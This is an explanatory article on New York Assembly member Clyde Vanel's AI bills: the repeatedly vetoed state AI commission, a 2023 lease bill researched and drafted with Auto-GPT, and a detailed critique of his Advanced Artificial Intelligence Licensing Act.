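# Clyde Vanel's New York State legislation on artificial intelligence

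## Vanel's role in the Assembly and the bills for a state AI commission

Clyde Vanel, a Democrat, represents a district in Queens in the New York State Assembly, the 150-seat lower house of the state legislature. Since 2019 he has introduced a series of bills on artificial intelligence (AI) as their prime sponsor, the member chiefly responsible for a bill. The first proposed a state commission on the technology, and Vanel has repeatedly reintroduced it. Others would license high-risk systems or require notices to users. An AI program researched and drafted another of the bills, a 2023 proposal on leases.

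Vanel is an intellectual property and business lawyer with his own firm. According to his official New York State Assembly biography, *Assemblyman Clyde Vanel*, he also runs an online trademark-filing service, flies planes, and edited a science and technology law journal at Boston University's law school. He has represented the 33rd District since 8 November 2016. Ballotpedia's *Clyde Vanel* lists his 2017 committees, none of which dealt with technology. He now chairs one of them, Banks, and the Assembly's Subcommittee on Internet and New Technology. He won re-election in 2024 for a two-year term that runs to the end of 2026.

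### How the 2019 bill became law

Vanel introduced the commission bill as A1746 on 16 January 2019, after an earlier version, A8821, had lapsed with the 2017–2018 session. A New York bill must pass the Assembly and the Senate in the same words before the governor can sign it, so sponsors look for a companion bill, a matching text in the other house that lets committees in both houses work on it at once. Senator Diane Savino introduced the companion, S3971, on 22 February. LegiScan's *NY A01746* (2019), a log of the Assembly bill's progress, lists 21 Democrats and five Republicans as sponsors.

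Savino's bill, S3971, went first to the Senate Internet and Technology Committee, which approved it 7–0 on 12 March. It moved through its first and second reports to third reading, the stage at which the full Senate can vote, in two days. It then waited two months while the sponsors rewrote it. Each amendment produces a new print of a bill with a letter after its number, and the letters in the two houses need not match. The final versions, Savino's S3971-B and Vanel's A1746-C, both date from 13 May.

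The first two versions of the bill in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3971B* (2019) gave the commission eleven members and seven questions to study. The last version added two members, whom the state's public universities would choose, and an eighth question, about the use of AI in the public sector.

The Senate passed Savino's bill, S3971-B, on 20 May by 59 votes to 1. In the Assembly, the Governmental Operations Committee approved Vanel's bill 14–0 the next day and sent it to Ways and Means, the committee that reviews bills with a cost to the state, which approved it 31–0 on 30 May. On 3 June, the Assembly substituted Savino's bill for Vanel's, a procedural step that let it complete passage with one vote because the Senate had already passed her version. LegiScan's *NY S03971* (2019) gives that vote as 141–1. The substitution is also why the law carries Savino's bill number, although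 Vanel had introduced his bill five weeks before hers.

The legislature delivered the bill to then-Governor Andrew Cuomo on 22 July 2019, and he signed it on 24 July as Chapter 110 of that year's laws. In a press release that the Lansing Star reprinted, Cuomo called it critical to "do everything in our power to understand" the "capabilities and potential pitfalls" of AI and automation.

### What the commission could do

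The act created a temporary state commission, a body that studies a question, reports and then expires. Its full name was the New York State Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Automation Commission. The text in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 3971-B* (2019) gave it eight subjects:

- what New York law already contains on AI, robotics and automation;
- which policies in other states have helped to build a system of regulation, and whether they would work as well in New York;
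- criminal and civil liability when "entities equipped with" these technologies cause a violation of the law;
- the effect on employment in the state;
- the effect on how confidential information is acquired and disclosed;
- possible restrictions on the use of the technologies in weapons;
- what the commission's own regulatory proposals might do to the technology industry;
- public-sector uses of AI and "cognitive technologies".

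The commission could add to this list. The act does not define AI, robotics or automation, so the members would have had to decide what their subject covered.

Eight officials appoint members across the successive versions. The governor appoints the most members in every version but never a majority, and the four legislative leaders together appoint one more than the governor.

| Who appoints | Companion bill as introduced, February 2019 | Law of July 2019 | A3361, 2025 |
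|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporary president of the Senate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Senate minority leader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speaker of the Assembly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Assembly minority leader | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chancellor of the State University of New York | – | 1 | 1 |
| Chancellor of the City University of New York | – | 1 | 1 |
| Attorney general | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Neither the 2019 act nor the 2025 bill requires members to know anything about AI. Members are reimbursed for expenses but receive no pay, and whoever appointed them can remove them. They elect a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, but only with all members present, so one absence would hold up the election.

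The commission had limited powers. The act let it hold hearings, take written testimony and do whatever else a thorough analysis required. Its members were to "study and make determinations", but those determinations had no legal force. The commission could not make rules or penalize companies, and the act gave it no subpoena power and appropriated no money. Carrying out its recommendations would have required another bill, or action by an agency that already had the authority.

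The commission's final report was due at least thirty days before the act expired on 31 December 2020, so by 1 December, a little over sixteen months after the signing. It was to go to the governor and the four legislative leaders, but the act did not require anyone to publish it.

The law created the commission, but the bill's legislative history ends with Cuomo's signature, so it does not show whether members were appointed, whether they met or whether they issued any reports. Vanel's later bills do not settle this either. The 2025 bill repeats the eight questions word for word and does not mention an earlier commission or any findings. This could be because the commission never produced anything, but it could equally be because Vanel reused an old text.

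### The 2023 bill and the joint veto

Vanel introduced a new bill for the commission, A4969, on 27 February 2023, more than two years after the first act had expired. The commission would have thirteen members and consider the same eight questions. James Sanders Jr., a Democratic senator from Queens, sponsored the companion bill, S6402.

This time nobody voted against the bill. LegiScan's *Votes* (2023) lists a 9–0 vote in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee on 23 May. A week later the bill cleared Ways and Means, the Rules Committee and the full Assembly in a single day, passing the Assembly 145–0. The Senate passed it 62–0 on 8 June. Because the Assembly had acted first, its bill now replaced the Senate's, and the legislation went forward under Vanel's bill number.

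Five months passed before the legislature delivered the bill. In the meantime, the Brooklyn Eagle's *Governor's panel to decide what role AI will have in New York* (2023) overstated the task force's power, describing it as one "which will decide how to regulate the technology". The members would have advised on regulation, while the governor and legislature would still have made the decisions.

*Senate Bill S6402* (New York State Senate, 2023) lists delivery to the governor on 13 November and the veto on 17 November, with the reference "memo.51". A veto memo is the governor's written statement of reasons. In New York, a two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, and both houses had passed A4969 by much more than that. But the Assembly tabled the bill on the day of the veto, and the record shows no override attempt.

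Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill along with 31 others that would have created commissions, task forces and offices or required studies and reports, and she issued one message for all of them. City & State's *On commissions and task forces, Hochul again issues dozens of vetoes* (2023) reports her reasoning that the bills would together cost $35 million, that the state's financial plan had no money for them, and that the legislature should therefore take them up in the budget. Hochul wrote that she shared "a strong interest" in the problems the bills addressed. She told agencies already working on those problems to continue, and to incorporate the bills' goals as far as practicable.

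The message gave no cost for any single bill. An even split of the $35 million would be about $1.1 million per bill, but there is no reason to think the costs were equal, since the bills ranged from a new Office of Native American Affairs to an annual report on climate spending. A commission of thirteen unpaid members would need some money for staff and travel. Without a figure that people outside the administration could check, nobody could say whether the saving was worth the loss of the study.

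Patrick Orecki of the Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, defended the principle. He told City & State that a governor has to protect the financial plan during the year, and that a cost added midway can open a gap. But he doubted that the principle fitted every bill in the batch. One would have made the health department publish home care data it already collected, which he thought should have cost nothing extra. He also put some of the blame on the legislature. Many of the vetoed bills listed their cost as "TBD" or "undetermined", and others claimed little or no cost, which he found "unrealistic or incomplete".

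Two Assembly sponsors of other bills complained publicly. Jessica González-Rojas called the veto of the home care bill disappointing, and Harvey Epstein said that the climate spending bill did not belong in a batch about studies. City & State did not quote Vanel. He responded in the legislature by introducing another bill the following year.

Hochul may have had reasons other than money for the veto. Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Kathy Hochul Vetoes Bill Forming AI Study Commission* (2023) noted that New York governors have traditionally disliked bills that order studies by bodies outside their direct control. Under A4969, Hochul would have chosen only five of the commission's thirteen members. At least seven other states and Puerto Rico had already approved AI studies of some kind.

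Still, the budget argument had some substance, because bills with money behind them did pass and get signed. In the same month, Hochul signed a bill for an Asian American and Pacific Islander commission, citing the funds the legislature had already set aside for it. A study of museums that she had vetoed in 2022 was included in the next year's final budget. A commission on affordable housing, which she vetoed the same year, was in both houses' budget proposals but not in the final budget. A sponsor could therefore get a proposal funded through the budget, but only if the leaders of both houses and the governor agreed on the money.

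### The fourteen-member versions

Vanel's 2024 bill, A9559, would have enlarged the commission to fourteen members, but it did not become law. He introduced the current version, A3361, on 27 January 2025, and Sanders again sponsored the companion, S6301. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 3361* (2025) gives the extra seat to the attorney general. Apart from that seat and a new expiry date, its wording is the same as that of the 2019 act. The bill still includes no appropriation, so it does not address Hochul's reason for the veto.

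Hochul has kept making that objection. In 2024 she vetoed 29 bills that she said would cost $24 million, according to the Capitol Pressroom's *Hochul nixes 29 task forces, commissions, reports*. The same article reports that she had made exceptions, approving separate bills for a child poverty council and a reparations commission, both with years of work ahead of them. She issued another blanket veto on the same grounds in December 2025. Some of the bills she vetoed again that month had passed both houses every year, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs some, vetoes nearly 50 bills amid year-end push* (2025).

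No record to date shows A3361 reaching the governor's desk. The Assembly passed it on 12 May 2025, but the Senate did not vote on it that year. BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3361* (2025) lists it as "died in Senate" on 7 January 2026, but this did not end the bill. When the second year of a session opens, a bill that has passed only one house returns to that house, which may pass it again. The Assembly did so on 28 January 2026. An Assembly roll call on the BillSponsor page contains only yes votes and excused absences.

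The bill then returned to the Senate Internet and Technology Committee, which had advanced the 2019 and 2023 versions. In June 2026, *NY A3361 2025* (2025), from the bill tracker PRIA, still listed that January referral as the last action. A3361 would require the commission to report by 1 December 2026 and would dissolve it on 31 December, so a signature in the last months of the year would leave its members little or no time for the study. If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, it lapses with the session, and Vanel or another legislator will need to reintroduce it with a new number and new dates.

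### Hochul's own commission

While A3361 sat in the Senate, Governor Hochul set up an AI commission herself. On 19 March 2026 (Tech:NYC, 2026), she announced the FutureWorks Commission at a breakfast for business leaders. It was to bring together AI experts, technology companies, workers' advocates and employers. City & State (2026) reported that they would propose policies to encourage innovation while protecting employees from automation.

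The commission has 20 members. *Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI and workforce* (2026) reports that Hochul appointed one of them, Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations. As of June, the first meeting was expected in late July. According to Allwork.Space, a series of listening sessions feeds into the commission's work, and its remit includes finding ways to monitor AI's effect on New York's workers with real-time data. When Hochul met the commission around the start of October, it was still preparing its recommendations, according to Browne (2026) in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. The recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

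Of Vanel's eight questions, the FutureWorks remit covers one in depth, the effect on employment, and touches on a second, the effect of regulation on the technology industry. Its announced task does not include liability for harm, confidential information, weapons or the state's own use of AI. But FutureWorks may well go further on employment than Vanel's commission would have. It has more members, a single main subject and an explicit instruction to consider data, while A3361 devotes one line to the labor market.

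Vanel's commission would report to the governor and to legislative leaders of both parties, who would choose six of its members, whereas FutureWorks advises the governor. Neither body can make rules, so the influence of its report depends on who wants to act on it. A governor is more likely to use recommendations she asked for than those from a commission she did not want. But every version of Vanel's bill would have given each minority-party leader a seat to fill, which a panel convened by the governor does not guarantee.

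## The 2023 lease bill drafted by AI, and Vanel's public views on the technology

Ten weeks after he introduced the 2023 commission bill, Vanel introduced Assembly Bill 6896, which an AI program had researched and drafted. The bill would make landlords give tenants a copy of their lease within 30 days of a written request. Open States' *A 6896* (2023) shows that it was referred to the Housing Committee on 8 May 2023. Vanel publicized the bill in July, which some press coverage gives as the month he introduced it.

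The bill would add a section to New York's Real Property Law giving the landlord or the landlord's agent a "duty to furnish" the lease. The duty would not cover a tenant who asked for it more than twice in a calendar year. This wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6511* (2025), Vanel's reintroduced version, whose official summary is identical to the 2023 bill's. The text sets no penalty for a landlord who ignores a request, and it does not address landlords who have lost the lease or tenancies based on a spoken agreement.

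### What the program did and what the staff did

Vanel's office used Auto-GPT, a program released in the spring of 2023 that ran on the same kind of language model as ChatGPT. The user gave it a goal, where a chatbot would need a new message for each step. Auto-GPT had the model break the goal into steps, such as searching the web, reading a page or saving a draft. It fed the result of each step back to the model to produce the next one, and repeated this until the model marked the goal as met or the user stopped it.

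Tyler Fritzhand, Vanel's legislative director, described the process to Fast Company, and Gizmodo's *NY Lawmaker Uses AI to Write Housing Bill* relayed his account in July 2023. Staff instructed the program to research New York law, find a gap in it, and write both a bill and the memorandum justifying it. They set the parameters and left it to run, which took a few hours and cost a few dollars.

Auto-GPT produced several bills, and people chose the lease bill to introduce in the Assembly. Another draft tried to close loopholes in the state's gun laws, but Fritzhand thought it too wonky. According to City & State's *New York Assembly member claims to have introduced the first bill*, the office also had to refine its broad query about gaps in state law. Staff reviewed the lease bill's text after it was drafted. Neither outlet printed Auto-GPT's original draft, so their readers could not tell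 how much the staff had rewritten.

A6896 came with an "AI disclosure" in which Vanel's office said that AI had researched and written the bill and its memo, and that humans had "reviewed and refined" the accuracy and language. The office promised to put the same notice on every bill that it used AI to research and draft "without significant human intervention".

Under that condition, a bill that staff heavily rewrote after an AI first draft might need no notice, and the office itself would judge what counted as significant. By October, Vanel was describing A6896 as "co-written" by AI, which implies that staff did more of the writing than the disclosure suggests. The printed text of the 2025 version contains no disclosure, although the sponsor's memo, a separate document, could contain one.

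### Whether it was the first bill written by AI

Vanel claimed to have introduced the first bill written by AI, but Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold had filed one more than three months earlier, on 20 January 2023. Finegold's bill, *An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2023), would require companies running large generative AI models to register with the state's attorney general, carry out regular risk assessments, and either watermark generated text or offer a way to authenticate it.

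Finegold's Massachusetts bill also casts doubt on City & State's description of Vanel's disclosure as "likely first-of-its-kind". The bill's last section acknowledges ChatGPT's help and assigns any errors to the "human authors". This notice would have become part of the law if the bill had passed.

Six days after Finegold, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution in Congress that ChatGPT had written. His office's press release, *REP LIEU INTRODUCES FIRST FEDERAL LEGISLATION EVER WRITTEN BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2023), includes the resolution and the prompt, which told ChatGPT that it was Lieu and asked for a resolution "generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". Such a resolution expresses an opinion and changes no law, so it is a weaker counterexample to Vanel's claim than Finegold's bill, which would have created duties that the attorney general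 could enforce in court.

Vanel can still make the narrower claim that his office asked AI to find a subject for legislation as well as write it, whereas Lieu and Finegold already knew what they wanted to legislate about and used ChatGPT for the wording. That may well have been new, but it is hard to be sure because legislators do not always disclose that they used AI. Ramiro Rosário, a council member in Porto Alegre, Brazil, did not disclose that ChatGPT had written a 2023 ordinance on replacing water meters, which the council passed unanimously. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law* (2025) describes it as the first enacted law known to have come from an AI.

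### Whether the program found a real gap

Some New York tenants already had a right to a copy of their lease. The Emergency Tenant Protection Act, one of the state's main rent-regulation laws, requires owners to give each tenant who signs a new or renewal lease a copy signed by both parties. Owners have 30 days to do this after receiving the lease signed by the tenant, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 10. Regulations*. A New York City rent-stabilization rule that Casemine reproduces sets the same deadline for renewals.

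Both rules apply at signing. They don't help a tenant who loses the copy a year later, and they don't cover apartments outside rent regulation. A6896 would have let any residential tenant with a lease request a copy at any point in the tenancy. The critics who spoke to reporters called the bill unimportant or toothless, but in their published remarks none of them cited an existing law that made it redundant. The bill therefore seems to have addressed a real, though small, gap in the law.

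In an October 2023 interview with City & State, *AI can be used to provide better services for New Yorkers*, Vanel said the program had identified a gap "not on the internet or anywhere", one that was not explicit in any data, laws or articles. This is hard to reconcile with what he told the same outlet in July, that the program had "scoured the internet" for the idea. He was not sure then whether the idea had come from other states' laws.

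Other states' laws are a plausible source for A6896, because California had a very similar rule. The civil code in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) requires a landlord to give the tenant a copy of the lease within 15 days of the tenant's signing it, and another copy once each calendar year within 15 days of a request. The code also covers the cases A6896 leaves out. An owner who no longer has the lease must give the tenant a written statement with the contact and payment details, a tenant with a spoken agreement gets a similar statement, and a new owner takes over these duties.

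So the idea was online well before 2023. Vanel may have meant only that nobody had pointed out that New York lacked such a rule, which is harder to check. Auto-GPT displayed its steps as it worked, so a log of the run would show any search that led to the California code. But the reports in City & State and Gizmodo include neither a log nor the exact prompt. Even a log might not settle the matter, because a language model can reproduce something from its training data without looking it up.

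### The objections and Vanel's replies

Housing specialists mostly objected to the choice of subject. Linda Rosenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Housing Committee, which had the bill, told The New York Times that AI had failed to identify "what the housing crisis is all about" and that people were not clamoring for copies of their leases. Yahoo's *AI Was Used To Address Housing Crisis* repeats her remarks. Ellen Davidson, a tenant attorney at the Legal Aid Society, called the text "a perfectly fine piece of drafting" on an issue "that seemingly nobody asked for".

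James Fishman, a lawyer, said that with no enforcement, the bill would probably help only tenants whose landlords were willing to comply anyway.

According to Gizmodo, Vanel's office knew that tenant groups did not rank the issue highly, but thought the program had found a problem other people had missed. This is possible, since advocates hear about evictions and rent increases, and a tenant who cannot get a copy of a lease may never call an advocate. But the office's view is only a guess, because the press coverage has no figure for how many tenants ask for their lease and are refused.

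Phil Siegel, founder of the organization CAPTRS, blamed the prompt. He thought the program would be more likely to produce something useful if it were given ten concerns tenants had reported about their landlords than if it were asked to find a gap in the law. This is probably the fairest criticism of the experiment, because a program that looks only for missing laws will find many that New York doesn't need.

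Some of Vanel's fellow legislators objected on principle. Vanel recalled in October that they told him voters had elected them and "not computer programs", and that legislators should write the bills. He replied that he did not write bills without a word processor either. He also pointed out that some members introduce bills drafted by outside groups, and argued that those members had no grounds to object to a draft from a chatbot. He said he did not take ready-made bills himself. Finally, he argued that the source of a draft does not matter much, because even a bill "from Mars" has to get through committee, pass both houses and win the governor's signature.

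That answers the fear that a program could make law. It is a weaker answer to Rosenthal's complaint, since the legislature has limited time and relies on sponsors to bring it problems worth solving. The word processor is also a poor comparison for this bill, because a word processor does not suggest what to legislate about. Vanel said he was amazed that the program had found a gap at all, but conceded that the bill was "not the Magna Carta".

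### What happened to the bill

A6896 never got a vote. The bill had one co-sponsor, Crystal Peoples-Stokes, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors*. The Assembly referred it to the Housing Committee again on 3 January 2024, and it lapsed when the session ended that year.

Vanel reintroduced the bill as A6511 on 5 March 2025, this time with no co-sponsors and no Senate companion bill, as the New York State Assembly's *A06511 Summary* shows. LegiList's *A 6511* (2025) dates the latest action to 7 January 2026 and lists the bill as still in the Housing Committee. It will lapse at the end of 2026 unless both houses pass it first.

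### Vanel's wider views

Vanel ran the experiment because he believed lawmakers should use a technology before they regulate it. "We can't be Luddites," he told The New York Times in 2023. In the October interview he said that people who can influence policy have to "wrestle with it, try it". He also said he had wanted to learn how AI would affect white-collar and blue-collar workers, and how it might change lawmaking. He had not repeated the experiment by then, but planned to use the tools more.

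Vanel has been uneasy about AI's effect on jobs but has not predicted mass replacement. In his July 2023 press release, he asked whether lawmakers and the staff who draft bills for the legislature should worry about losing their work to AI. He told City & State that he regarded AI in its current form as a tool rather than a replacement.

Since then, AI drafting has become much more common. According to MLex, Arizona passed a bill on election deepfakes in May 2024 whose author, Representative Alexander Kolodin, had used ChatGPT on part of the text. In Congress, staff and outside groups now send the House's drafting lawyers more AI-drafted bills than they can keep up with. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the lawyers spend longer fixing these drafts than writing the bills from scratch would take. For these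 lawyers at least, Vanel was right that AI would not replace drafters, but it has added to their work instead of helping as he hoped.

Vanel also wants people to disclose when AI has helped them write something. In October 2023 he said that society had to work out "credit and citation", and noted that some educational institutions accepted AI-assisted work if the writer cited the program, while others were much stricter. *Assembly Bill A11684*, which the Rules Committee introduced in September 2026 at the request of Assembly Member Pirozzolo, would require legislators to announce aloud when AI had drafted their floor remarks "in whole or in part". The requirement would not cover bills, but its threshold for disclosure is lower than the one Vanel set for his own office.

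He has been less specific about regulation. In the same interview, he said that industry, academics, policymakers and "futurist ethicists" should work out the guardrails together through the commission then awaiting Hochul's signature. He wanted rules that supported growth and innovation while minimizing potential harms.

Asked how the state might use AI in the future, Vanel mostly described what government was already doing. He counted speed and red-light cameras as AI, along with New York City's planned cameras to detect loud vehicles and construction sites. He acknowledged that drivers were angry about the tickets, and that the loss of toll booth operators had "implications also". Most of his examples were ways of issuing fines, but he presented them all as better service for New Yorkers.

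His position had changed little by May 2024, when he was promoting a bill to make companies warn users that chatbots can be wrong. He told City & State that he wanted developers' systems to "get smarter and better", but also wanted people to understand that "they're not perfect" (*Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session*, 2024).

In his published remarks to City & State in 2023 and 2024, Vanel discussed AI's societal, ethical, workforce and productivity effects. He did not mention catastrophic risk or humans losing control of AI, and the questions printed in the October interview did not raise either subject. A few press interviews are weak evidence of his views on these risks, and the licensing bill he introduced that October, which covers systems capable of serious harm, is better evidence.

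## The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act

Vanel introduced the licensing bill, A8195, on 27 October 2023. It would require anyone who operates a high-risk AI system in New York to get a license from the secretary of state. It would also ban some uses of AI and make it a crime to let the source code of a high-risk system spread out of control. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* (New York State Assembly, 2023) opens with findings that "excessive and burdensome" regulation could hurt national security and the economy, and with a promise of "non-intrusive safeguards". Vanel described a similar balance in interviews, but the 20 pages that follow are much stricter than this opening suggests.

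### Which systems count as high-risk

The bill defines an advanced AI system as any software that "autonomously performs functions traditionally requiring human intelligence". The system is high-risk if it can significantly harm the liberty, emotional, psychological, financial, physical or privacy interests of even one person, or if it has significant implications for governance, infrastructure or the environment. Systems designed to do any of these ten things are always high-risk:

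- cause material harm to people, wildlife or the environment;
- manage or significantly influence health care, including diagnosis, treatment plans, drug recommendations and patient records;
- control vehicles, aircraft or other transport that would probably endanger people or the environment if it malfunctioned;
- profile people psychologically for targeted advertising, to predict their behavior or to manipulate how they use a product;
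- manage, control or create critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity or construction;
- control or significantly affect financial systems, including stock trading and credit scoring;
- assist, replace or augment human decisions in law enforcement, the courts, the executive, the legislature or any government agency;
- enable advanced surveillance;
- use or develop autonomous weapons that can cause harm without meaningful human intervention;
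- decode or interpret neural or cognitive activity.

The definition sets no minimum for company size, number of users or computing power. Some of its categories are also very broad. A program that helps a legislator's staff choose a subject for a bill assists decision-making in the legislature, so Auto-GPT, which Vanel's office had used for the lease bill a few months earlier, could well have counted as high-risk.

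A company has to register only if its system "more likely than not" meets the definition. The definition is so broad that this condition would excuse few companies.

### Registration and licensing

Anyone who develops a high-risk system in New York, even in part, must register it by applying for a license once the system is in active use, wherever that use takes place. A separate section forbids anyone to operate a high-risk system in New York "without first obtaining a license". A developer who waits until launch to register, as the first rule allows, will already have broken the second if the system runs in New York, so it is safer to apply before launch.

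Developers of autonomous weapons need a license to build them, while developers of other high-risk systems need one only to operate them. Before active development starts, weapons developers must also send the secretary a description of the weapon, its intended uses, their plans for reducing its risks, and the names and addresses of everyone involved. The secretary can stop the project if it seems likely to violate the bill's ethical code or its list of prohibited uses. That list includes weapons that no human can manage or override, so few autonomous weapons could get a license.

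Applicants apply under oath, describe every known general use of the system and pay a fee. The secretary can refuse a license if the "ethics, experience, character and general fitness" of the applicant, or of anyone associated with the applicant, do not inspire confidence that the business will be run honestly, fairly and efficiently. The secretary must also refuse to license a system with a prohibited use, unless the state itself uses or closely oversees it. The grounds for refusal do not include poor performance. A secretary who thought a diagnostic model missed too many tumors would have to either argue that this reflected on the applicant's experience or fitness, or grant the license and deal with the model in a later review.

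If the secretary suspects that an unregistered system is high-risk, they can order its creators to stop developing it and cut off access while the department reviews it. A hearing, at which the public can comment, is then held to decide whether the system is high-risk. Creators who knew they probably had to register and willfully did not could face punitive fines and a ban on future licenses.

A 16-member advisory council would comment on license applications but could not decide them. It would consist of the secretary, eleven other state officials and four people from the AI industry. The bill reserves no seats for consumers, workers or academic researchers.

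License fees would have to cover the whole cost of the program. This partly answers the budget objection that Governor Hochul made to Vanel's commission a few weeks later. But the department could hire staff only "within the limits provided by appropriation", so the legislature would still have to budget money for them.

### What a license holder must do

Each operator must set up an ethics and risk management board of at least five people. The company's members, officers and directors cannot serve on it. The bill states that board members do not have to be employees, which implies that ordinary employees can serve. A board could therefore be less independent than it looks.

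Every year the board must send the secretary a report on each licensed system. It has to list all possible uses, "whether likely or unlikely", and assess the potential harm of each one regardless of its probability. It must also include a plan to reduce each risk, a review of the past year's failures and any conflicts of interest on the board. A board member who misrepresents a risk commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $500, six months in jail or both. The bill does not explicitly require the misrepresentation to be deliberate, which could make it hard to recruit the five board members.

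The secretary periodically reviews each system's source code and results, and can issue binding recommendations. The company must then produce a plan and a timetable for carrying them out. Changes to a system fall under four headings:

| Type of change | Definition | Time for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Minor improvements, error corrections, cosmetic changes, or anything else intended to improve functionality, compatibility, security or performance | No approval needed |
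| Modification | A change to the source code that alters how the system makes decisions | 30 business days, extendable by up to 30 |
| Upgrade | A change to the source code that adds features or functions | 30 business days, extendable by up to 30 |
| Rewrite | A change so large that it creates a new version or undoes much of the secretary's original assessment | 180 business days, extendable by up to 180 days |

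If the secretary does not answer in time, a modification or upgrade counts as approved. The bill has no such rule for new licenses and sets no deadline for deciding on them.

The system must also create a log every time it operates, and the company must keep these logs for ten years, along with a backup of every version of the system. The company must be able to shut down the system, or a major part of it, safely and indefinitely within a reasonable time. It must also report any malfunction that harmed or could have harmed someone.

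### The ethical code, prohibited uses and crimes

The bill's ethical code has nine principles, whose initials spell "reactions": respect, equity, accountability, care, trust, inclusivity, oversight, notice and safety. Under these principles, systems should respect people's autonomy and privacy, treat them fairly, cause no unjustified harm and stay under meaningful human oversight. The code binds everyone who develops or operates a high-risk system, with or without a license.

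Every principle is worded as advice about what people or systems "should" do, yet a violation could bring a civil penalty of up to the violator's gain or the damage caused, whichever is greater. A company would struggle to know in advance whether its product was inclusive enough to avoid a penalty.

Five uses are prohibited for all AI systems, high-risk or not:

- subliminal techniques meant to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm, or that exploit a group's vulnerabilities to similar ends;
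- inflicting physical or emotional harm without a valid law enforcement or self-defense purpose;
- predicting people's behavior and acting on the prediction in a way that harms their liberty, emotional, psychological or financial interests without legal justification;
- acquiring, keeping or spreading personal or non-public data in violation of privacy, security or hacking laws;
- autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

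Knowingly operating such a system is a class D felony. The secretary can allow an exception after a public hearing, but only for systems that the state itself uses or continuously oversees.

The bill's other main crime is letting a high-risk system become "uncontained". A system is uncontained when so many people have copied critical parts of its source code that controlling its use is practically impossible. The definition covers only people copying code, not an AI escaping from its operators. A company's officers or employees who willfully let this happen without the secretary's written permission commit a class E felony, the lowest grade of felony in New York. If they were negligent, the crime is a class A misdemeanor. People who had no knowledge of the risk or of the circumstances are not liable.

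The charge rises to a class C felony, even for negligence, if the system is prohibited or falls under paragraph (f) of the high-risk definition, which covers financial systems. The reference to paragraph (f) is probably a drafting error, because the bill elsewhere singles out paragraph (i), on autonomous weapons, for stricter treatment. As written, an engineer who negligently leaked credit-scoring code would face a more serious charge than one who deliberately published the code that runs a power grid.

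### An example: a small firm with a diagnostic model

Suppose an eight-person firm in Buffalo builds a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model is high-risk because it influences diagnosis, regardless of the firm's size. The firm can train the model and test it on old images without a license, but it needs one before a New York hospital uses the model on patients.

Applicants must recruit the ethics board before applying, because the application must give each member's name and home address. They then pay the fees and wait for the secretary's decision, which has no deadline. The hospital's software may also need a certificate that it meets the state's cybersecurity standards before it can connect to the model.

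Once the model is in use, the firm keeps a log of every scan. At 200 scans a day, it would have about 730,000 logs after ten years, which are cheap to store. The annual report is harder because the board has to consider far-fetched uses of the model, such as a veterinarian trying it on dogs, as well as cases that are useful to consider, such as a doctor using it on children when the firm trained it on adults.

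A year later the firm wants the model to find lung nodules too, which counts as an upgrade because it is a new function. The firm builds the upgrade in a test environment and sends the secretary its purpose, the reason for it and an assessment of any new risks. The secretary has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to respond and can extend this to about twelve weeks. If the firm hears nothing by then, it can release the upgrade. If the secretary rejects the upgrade, they must give reasons and explain how the firm can get approval.

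Suppose that, during the wait, the firm discovers that the model misses pneumonia in images from one brand of scanner. The repair corrects an error, so it is an update and the firm can release it at once. But it also changes how the model makes decisions, so it is a modification and needs approval. The firm must either risk its license by releasing the repair without approval or wait up to twelve weeks, leaving a known fault in place unless it withdraws the model. A sensible secretary would approve the repair quickly, but the bill has no faster process for safety fixes.

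### Source code and hosting platforms

The firm would probably make the repair by retraining the model on more images, which would change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, but might leave the source code the same. The bill defines modifications, upgrades and rewrites as changes to source code, and doesn't say whether weights count. If they don't, a company could completely change how its model behaves without asking anyone. The same gap affects the rule on uncontained systems, since someone who copies a model's weights may be able to run it with code that is already public.

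For source code that the public can use, modify or distribute, the bill treats the platform hosting the code as the operator. A code-sharing site would therefore need an ethics board for the high-risk projects its users upload, and would have to keep the logs those systems generate. In practice it could not keep these logs, because people download the code and run it on their own machines. If several sites host the same project, each of them is an operator.

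A platform's easiest response would be to remove anything that might be high-risk. The project's developers would also have a reason not to publish, since widespread copying without the secretary's permission could be a felony. The rule would apply equally to a university group sharing a tool for reading medical scans, though Vanel may have intended it for dangerous systems.

### The case for and against licensing before use

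According to the findings that introduce the bill's prohibited uses, once someone has created sufficiently dangerous source code, people outside New York and the United States can obtain it, and no law or existing technology can then reliably prevent its misuse. This is a reasonable argument for early control over what people build and publish. It supports the licensing rules less well, because systems in nine of the ten high-risk categories need no license until someone uses them, and the code could leak long before that.

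A better argument for licensing is that the people at risk often cannot judge a system. A patient cannot tell whether the model reading an X-ray is any good, and can sue only after it has missed something. Licensing makes the company wait while the state checks the system, so the patient does not bear the risk in the meantime. The state would also know who was operating these systems, because the bill requires a public directory of license holders.

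The costs of a board, an annual report and an approval process would burden small firms most. Large companies could absorb these costs, and might even benefit if the costs kept competitors out. The department would need staff who can assess source code in fields as different as medicine, aviation and finance. Because the grounds for refusing a license mostly concern the applicant's character, the license would protect the public less than people might expect.

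Licensing makes most sense where a system has a known purpose and an error can injure someone, as with diagnosis or driving. A bill limited to such systems, with safety tests as a condition of the license, would be much easier to justify. A8195 applies the same procedure to advertising software and office assistants, whose purposes and dangers are less clear.

### The 2025 version

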